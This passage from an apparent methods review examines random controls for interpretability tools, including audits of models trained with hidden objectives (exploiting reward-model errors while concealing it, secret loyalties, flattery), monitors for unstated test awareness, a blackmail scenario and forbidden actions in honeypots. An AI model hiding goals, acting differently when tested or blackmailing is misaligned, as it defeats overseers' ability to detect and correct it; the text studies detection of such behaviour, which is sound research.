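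The random charts contained no information, so they cannot explain the 60.2 per cent score. The screen also displayed an error for each model, and Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants may have picked the model with the lower error, although the instructions warned against it. Choosing that way gives the right answer in five of the ten pairs with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the placebo groups' scores. Without a placebo, the researchers would probably have attributed the effect of this cue to the explanations.

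Such controls remained unusual. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) notes that they are standard in medicine but not in tests of new interfaces. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) did include a wrong-model control, in which people guessing ages from photographs saw one model's predictions beside another model's heatmaps. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shuffled written explanations between cases. Accuracy was 45.0 per cent with no explanation, 47.9 with the right one and 45.8 with one written for a different case. With 240 answers in each of the last two groups, the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit of 10 points. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by contrast, people did significantly better on chess puzzles after informative explanations than after empty ones.

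### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested human auditors on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to have a hidden objective. The objective was to please reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training, even at its users' expense. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that found 52 systematic errors in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly preferred recipes that include chocolate and disliked advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

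*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found its hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data. Between them they used SAE features, data analysis and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

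This is a weak controlled comparison. If access made no difference and one team happened to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the black-box team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which of the two they needed.

### SAE features or training data

Later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues gave such agents an SAE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded when the SAE's own training data included the invented documents and failed when it did not. An SAE trained on incriminating documents may therefore be little more than an indirect way to search them.

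Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE trained only on general data. The SAE did not reliably help the auditing agent, whether or not the agent could also search the model's training data. The agents' reports cited features for single habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model's errors.

Searching the data was effective without any interpretability tool. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often looked for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford study almost immediately. They did better than agents with access to all the training data, which tended to search the later stages of training because they assumed the fault lay there. In these experiments, access to the documents explains the success, and the SAE adds little. The human teams may have benefited more from their SAE, but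 nobody ran the game with the SAE but without the data.

### Turning activations into text

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. Take an activation h from one layer of the model.
2. Give it to the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of a token. The verbalizer writes a description z of up to a few hundred words.
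3. Give only z to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Train both copies to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

A description that left out most of what the activation contains would give a poor estimate of it. Training starts with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point in a text. The estimates explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training.

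As with SAEs, an NLA can reconstruct well and still make false claims. Its descriptions often include false statements about the text the model has just read, and the rate of these errors stayed about the same throughout training. Most of the errors are related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable.

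Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the reward-model audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, giving it various combinations of conversation, SAE, NLA and training-data search. An audit succeeded if the report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help those that searched only the pretraining documents, and it did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

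Two choices made the test easier than a real audit. The researchers read the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. Text from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the original rules had undervalued it. The change was reasonable, but it favours tools that read internals.

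### The missing placebo

The comparisons in this audit remove tools or swap one for another, but none gives the auditor NLA descriptions from the wrong model or in shuffled order. The SAE comparison partly substitutes for this missing control, since the SAE also gave the auditor plenty of internal evidence to read and did not help. The success criterion is also demanding, because an agent is unlikely to identify a documented set of reward-model biases just by having more text to read.

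A placebo would still show whether the verbalizer's descriptions come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights, which the SAE comparison cannot show. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contain what that model learned about the Oxford study. When it writes that a chocolate recipe reflects "known reward model biases", the words may come from those weights rather than the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found this problem in earlier methods, whose descriptions often reflected information in the describing model more than information in the target model.

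Two swaps would help show whether a verbalizer's output comes from the activations it reads or from its own training. In the first, the misaligned model's verbalizer would read activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts. If it still mentioned the Oxford study, that output would come from its training. In the second, a verbalizer built from the ordinary model would read the misaligned model's activations. If it described exploiting a reward model, it could not have learned that from the invented documents.

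The source of the text hardly matters for discovering the objective, because getting a copy of the suspect model to reveal what the original conceals is a good way to audit it. It does matter when an auditor cites the text as evidence of what the model was processing at a particular moment.

Other experiments in the same work do include random or neutral controls. In one, the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, which suggests that the description reflected something the model used.

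### Fifty-six models with known secrets

A test that uses only one planted objective is narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

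The table gives the average success rate for some of the 13 sets of tools. All of them included ordinary conversation.

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer the auditor has begun, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
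| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. A helper model writes a varied set of prompts for them and returns all the answers. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, they scored 34.5 to 35.0 per cent, slightly below conversation alone.

The no-tool control matches the auditor's effort but not the amount of evidence. Each audit ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, and the tools' output did not count towards this limit. Part of the gain from the tools may therefore come from seeing many more of the model's answers. A closer control would give the auditor as many answers as the tools do, but to randomly chosen everyday questions.

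Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped mainly on easy cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, with the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the auditor did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with these tools than without them. SAEs gave little benefit overall. In one highlighted example, an SAE raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 audit in 16 to 8 in 16. The p-value for this comparison alone is about 0.02, but there are 672 such comparisons across 56 models and 12 additional tools, and some will look this good by chance.

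The honesty result shows why an audit needs the no-tool condition. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. None of the 13 sets of tools used another model's output as a control, although this would be easy to arrange with 56 models. Each auditor would receive the SAE features or steered answers of a model with a different secret. How often it then reported the other model's secret would show how readily it accepts what the tool suggests.

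The natural comparison for a fine-tuned model is the version it started from. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons between the two versions and reported that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method needs the original weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Tracing a behaviour to training documents

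Training-data attribution scores training documents by how much they contributed to a particular output. An auditor who noticed the chocolate recipes could use it to look for the Oxford study. As a control, the auditor would read the same number of randomly selected documents. If one document in 1,000 is evidence of the hidden objective, the probability that a random sample of 100 includes at least one such document is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. Keyword search is a harder baseline to beat, since agents quickly found the study by searching for "reward model".

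To test whether the scores identify causes, a researcher would remove the top-scoring documents, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour weakens more than it does after removing the same number of documents chosen at random.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which score documents by gradients, the model's internal states, similarity according to a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. It covered 35 fine-tuned models, with 1,000 random documents for each.

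One test used one method's scores to predict which of two randomly chosen documents another method would rank higher. Most pairs of methods did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between methods of the same family. Across families, only the word-based and embedding methods predicted each other's rankings with more than 65 per cent accuracy. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible, so two auditors who chose different methods could easily read different documents.

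The methods also differ in what counts as related. Word-based scores often reflected repeated prompt templates. Some other methods grouped refusals of unsafe requests with unrelated statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, which could lead an auditor tracing a suspicious refusal to documents about cutoff dates.

Schoenegger and Roth use 50 per cent as a baseline for agreement between attribution methods. They did not include random selection of documents as a control, and they deliberately left out how well the methods perform in use. Agreement between two methods would not show that either is right, and the same is true of methods that locate facts in weights. Of the earlier studies they review, those that compare attribution scores with influence measured by retraining are the most relevant to an audit.

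### Monitors in production

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to safety work with earlier benefits. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

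In published experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unstated awareness of being tested. They read 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and flagged the transcript if any NLA description mentioned a test. They also flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions used as a control, both conversations about designing evaluations. They took this 4 per cent as the approximate noise level, and 10 of 16 evaluations exceeded 5 per cent. But with two flags in 50, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the noise level runs from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so an evaluation needs to be well above 5 per cent to be distinguished from noise.

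Reading so few tokens can also miss the signal. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than could be flagged from the model's own written remarks, because those remarks took up a small part of a long answer. Reading more tokens would catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms. If false alarms occurred independently at each token, reading 500 tokens instead of 50 would raise the share of flagged coding sessions from 4 to about 34 per cent.

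## The minimum controls a safety use should report

Brain-imaging researchers had to deal with false discoveries before AI researchers did. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found places in the fish's brain whose signals seemed to predict emotional situations. It tested each of the thousands of small cubes, called voxels, that make up a scan, but didn't correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and the threshold is 0.001, about ten will pass by chance.

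Méloux and colleagues, who named their paper after the salmon, argue that interpretability research has this problem and a harder one. Correcting for the number of tests was enough to fix the salmon result. In a neural network, different explanations can fit the same data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. For example, if either of two attention heads can produce an answer alone, circuits containing only one of them will reproduce the model's behaviour, whichever head is included.

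One proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher specifies which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed (for example, circuits of at most 20 heads) and how to measure errors. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error. The researcher also reports how uncertain the estimate is, as researchers do in clinical trials. When many explanations tie for the smallest average error, the uncertainty is large.

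Researchers can test such an estimate against the null hypothesis that the network's computation is random. Méloux and colleagues apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights and calculate a p-value with the counting rule given earlier. In one trial, they trained probes (simple classifiers that read a network's activations) on BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer passed the comparison with 20 random copies of BERT. When they trained probes to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

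With 20 random copies, a layer has to beat all of them to reach significance at the 0.05 level, so it fails if even one copy scores well enough by chance. For the film reviews, the advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and some of those layers might have passed a larger test.

A random network is sometimes the wrong comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) rejected one as the control for a gradient-based measure, because gradients in a randomized network are orders of magnitude larger. It used a random direction in the trained network instead. Editing, unlearning and steering usually need a control within the trained network, since the claim is about which parts of that network to act on.

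### Making the claim precise enough to fail

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) asks researchers to state five things before they score anything: the quantity they want to explain (such as the probability of a word), what they hold fixed, which output they are explaining, how the model generates it, and which features may receive a score.

Suppose a model invents a fact while summarizing a document. If the analyst scores the whole input, most of the attribution may go to the words the model has just written, because they help predict the next one, even if the document also mattered. To find out which part of the document mattered, the analyst has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document. In Nguyen's test on 120 general-knowledge questions, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the attribution and the question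 received 25 per cent. When Nguyen excluded the model's own words, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

These choices also determine the right random control. A random ranking should cover only the features that may receive a score, and the test should measure the same quantity that the scores explain. Nguyen ran a test that met both conditions. Integrated gradients beat random orderings for 91 per cent of target words when tokens were deleted in rank order, and for 78 per cent when they were restored in that order, whereas a useless ranking would win about half the time. A completeness check would have rejected the same scores, because their sum typically missed the change in output by about half or more.

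Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, similarly say that researchers who claim a component causes a behaviour should list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one of them and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. For a claim about where a fact is stored, one assumption is that an edit elsewhere would probably have failed. Editing random locations tests this directly.

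In a closer reading of ten papers, none had a section dedicated to such assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. This is better evidence than Lin and Liu's report that none of 30 papers had such a section, because their coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details and could hardly have found one.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), another position paper, covers explainable AI as a whole and offers a five-point checklist: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of whether the explanation matches the model, a concrete application, and evaluation in the intended setting with its users. A study could satisfy all five points without a random control. The paper's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests that more specific advice would help, since 44.1 per cent said they did not know how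 to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5 per cent had either not checked that it matched the model or assumed that it did.

### Building the control into the evaluation

The most explicit demand for random controls comes from genomics. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) ask anyone who explains a model of DNA sequences to compare the attribution scores with random scores, and suggest also comparing them with scores for shuffled sequences. They ask researchers with more computing time to mask the top-ranked positions as well, and to report how much more this changes the prediction than random masking does. They advise stopping if the attribution methods strongly disagree or perform near random, but that may be premature if the test was too small to show a difference.

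These rules are meant to counter the habit of publishing only successes. Zhou, Huang and Li used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86 per cent used only one attribution method, and that most reported just one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology. In their own experiments on five DNA-binding proteins, all five attribution methods almost always missed the binding site for two of the proteins, a failure that a few well-chosen examples would have hidden.

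Korznikov and colleagues recommend comparing a new SAE design, score by score, with their three partly random baselines described earlier. All four SAEs should have the same training data and settings, and researchers should repeat the comparison with several random seeds where feasible.

The protocol also specifies how to draw the random directions, and this choice greatly affects the baselines' scores. In one test, replacing evenly spread directions with ones that varied in the same way as the model's activations raised the variance explained by the frozen decoder from 43 to 57 per cent. The same change lowered the frozen encoder's figure from 47.5 to 11.2 per cent. The protocol uses the better-scoring option for each baseline, which makes the baselines harder for the new SAE to beat.

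"Several" seeds should mean at least four. With three runs of the SAE and three of a baseline, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six are the SAE's, so a rank-based test cannot give a p-value below 1/20. With four of each, the minimum is 1/70. The protocol would detect a score that hardly depends on what the SAE has learned, but not a wrong label on a particular feature.

The *SteerCheck* protocol for steering has six steps, including the rules for matching disturbance and reporting cosines described earlier. It also requires researchers to report separately the size of the effect, how much it exceeds the effect of random directions, whether it reverses when they subtract the direction, and whether accuracy changes. Luo and colleagues show why one number is not enough. They steered two models with a direction meant to keep them to the facts when a user is wrong, and scored each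 model in two ways. On a new set of 64 facts, steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong. It also lowered three of the four scores when the user was right, so the direction may have just made the models contradict people. A random control cannot detect this problem, because the direction does have an effect and only its label is wrong.

Researchers can still undermine a good control by changing the rules after seeing the results. The sandbagging study did this when it counted a control feature as relevant after it had scored well. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) specified in advance the data split, the layers, the method for computing the direction and six predictions with numerical pass marks. The researchers saved this plan in version control before computing any result on the held-out data. Each prediction had one chance to pass, and the paper also reported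 the failures.

### A checklist for four uses

The table combines these proposals with practices from the experiments on each use. Items marked with an asterisk appear in a published study or proposal. The others are inferences from how the comparison works.

| | Editing | Unlearning | Steering | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | Other layers or components of the same kind* | Other weights* | Random directions* and random features from the same dictionary* | The tool's output for a different model, and an audit without the tool* |
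| What to match | Number and type*, with the best edit found for each* | Number in each layer, amount forgotten*, effort spent on tuning | Layer and token positions*, disturbance on neutral prompts* | Amount and format of the output, the auditor's budget* |
| Number of draws | Every layer if there are few*, otherwise at least 19 | 19 sets of weights if affordable | 99 or more | Several models with different secrets, many audits of each |
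| Outcome | New answer to reworded questions*, unrelated facts* | Retained knowledge at equal forgetting*, recovery after retraining* | Behaviour in coherent answers*, the opposite case*, other abilities* | Correct findings and false accusations |
| Fixed in advance | Layers, test facts, pass mark | Objective, level of forgetting at which to compare | Rule for setting strength*, test prompts, pass mark* | Grading rules, number of guesses |

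A p-value as low as 0.05 requires at least 19 random draws, and one as low as 0.01 requires at least 99. Steering experiments can use more draws because a new random direction needs no training. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.010 for all eight of its comparisons with random directions. That is 1/101, the smallest value its 100 draws allow, so the true p-values may be much lower.

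In unlearning, each random draw requires a separate training run, so a team that can run only five should report the average difference with a confidence interval.

### A worked example with a rare behaviour

Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2 per cent of test scenarios. A team has found a direction that seems to represent awareness of being tested, and expects the rate to rise to 4 per cent when it suppresses that direction. The team needs enough scenarios to measure the change and enough random directions to show that the choice of direction matters.

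For the first purpose, let p be the rate without steering and q the rate with it. A standard approximation for the number of scenarios in each condition is

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the two-sided 0.05 level. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.04, n is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140. The table gives n for other effects.

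| Rate with the direction suppressed | Scenarios per condition |
|---|---|
| 0% | 385 |
| 1% | 2,320 |
| 4% | 1,140 |
| 6% | 370 |
| 10% | 135 |

A test with 100 scenarios is far too small to detect most of these effects. In about 13 per cent of such tests, the unsteered model would never take the forbidden action.

The number of random directions needed depends on what effect they have. Suppose first that they have none, so the true rate under each stays at 2 per cent. Their measured rates still vary by chance. With 100 scenarios and 99 random directions, the chosen direction would reach a p-value of 0.05 only about 28 per cent of the time. With 500 scenarios, it would do so about 80 per cent of the time. Using only 19 random directions lowers this to about 75 per cent, and doubling the scenarios to 1,000 then raises it to about 95 per cent. In this case, adding scenarios helps more than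 adding directions.

If random directions do have effects, and their true rates are spread around 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the chosen direction's rate of 4 per cent is higher than about 97.7 per cent of theirs. Even with unlimited scenarios, a test with 19 random directions would detect this difference only 64 per cent of the time, while a test with 99 would detect it 92 per cent of the time. With 1,140 scenarios and 99 random directions, the test would detect it roughly 60 per cent of the time.

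A reasonable plan is therefore to estimate the spread in a pilot study on separate scenarios, then test about 1,140 scenarios with 99 random directions. Including the unsteered model and the chosen direction, this makes 101 conditions and about 115,000 answers. Using 19 random directions would reduce the total to about 24,000 answers. The Sonnet 4.5 test, with 100 honeypots and ten random features, was too small to establish a change from 2 to 4 per cent.

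If the team tries several directions and highlights the best, it has the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon study. With 14 candidates, the simplest correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by 14, which gives 1/280. The team needs at least 279 random directions to get a p-value that low.

### Objections to requiring these controls

One objection is that random directions are too easy to beat. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any direction computed from real text is more closely related to the model's behaviour than a random one. Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the chosen one had 73 per cent of its effect when the size of the disturbance was equal. Beating random directions is therefore weak evidence that a team has found the right one.

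A safety use should keep the random control, which several well-known methods have failed to beat, and add a comparison with the best simple method for the same job. For steering, that is usually a prompt or a difference of means. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite SAE steering's poor results against simpler baselines as a sign that explanations are far from practical use. For editing, the simple method is to edit the layer that works best on a separate set of facts. An auditor can compare a tool with keyword search or with a large, varied set of prompts.

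Random pushes can also change a model's behaviour. In the main *SteerCheck* experiment, random directions had on average 26.5 per cent of the chosen direction's effect, and the strongest 5 per cent of them had more than 55 per cent. The single random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* lowered the measured behaviour by 7.8 percentage points at one strength. The random directions that Raj tested had an average effect close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the chosen ones. Such a low average can still include large positive and negative effects that cancel out.

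A study should report the unsteered result and the result for each random direction, not just the difference between the chosen direction and the random average. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports at least the range. Its main effect was between 4.84 and 5.06, depending on which of its five random vectors the researchers subtracted.

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre chip to train each SAE. At that rate, training with four seeds takes 48 hours for the SAE under test and 144 hours for the three baselines. That is a lot of compute for a small laboratory but little for a developer of large models. Some checks need almost no compute, such as calculating the cosines between the chosen and random directions, which requires no new model runs.

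A team can also save money by stopping early when a method is doing badly. If it plans 99 draws and five of them have already matched the method, the final p-value cannot be lower than 6/100, so the remaining draws cannot bring it down to 0.05. A method whose choice is average reaches that point after about ten draws.

The last objection is that strict requirements could delay useful tools. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that quick experiments with new methods help practitioners now while better foundations may take years. They reply that neglecting the foundations can be shortsighted, because sound principles may bring larger and more lasting advances than a series of small improvements. They found that 76.5 per cent of their survey respondents considered explanations at least moderately helpful, but they note that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations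 they misunderstand.

Requiring the control only for claims, and not for every use of the tool, can keep the delay small. An auditor can follow a lead from an untested tool and confirm it by other means, such as finding the training document that caused the behaviour. A developer who finds no hidden objective with the same tool, and cites this as evidence that the model doesn't have one, has no other way to confirm the claim and should run the control first. Even if a method fails the control, part of it may still be useful. If unlearning works equally well on randomly chosen weights, the developer can keep the unlearning and skip the attribution.
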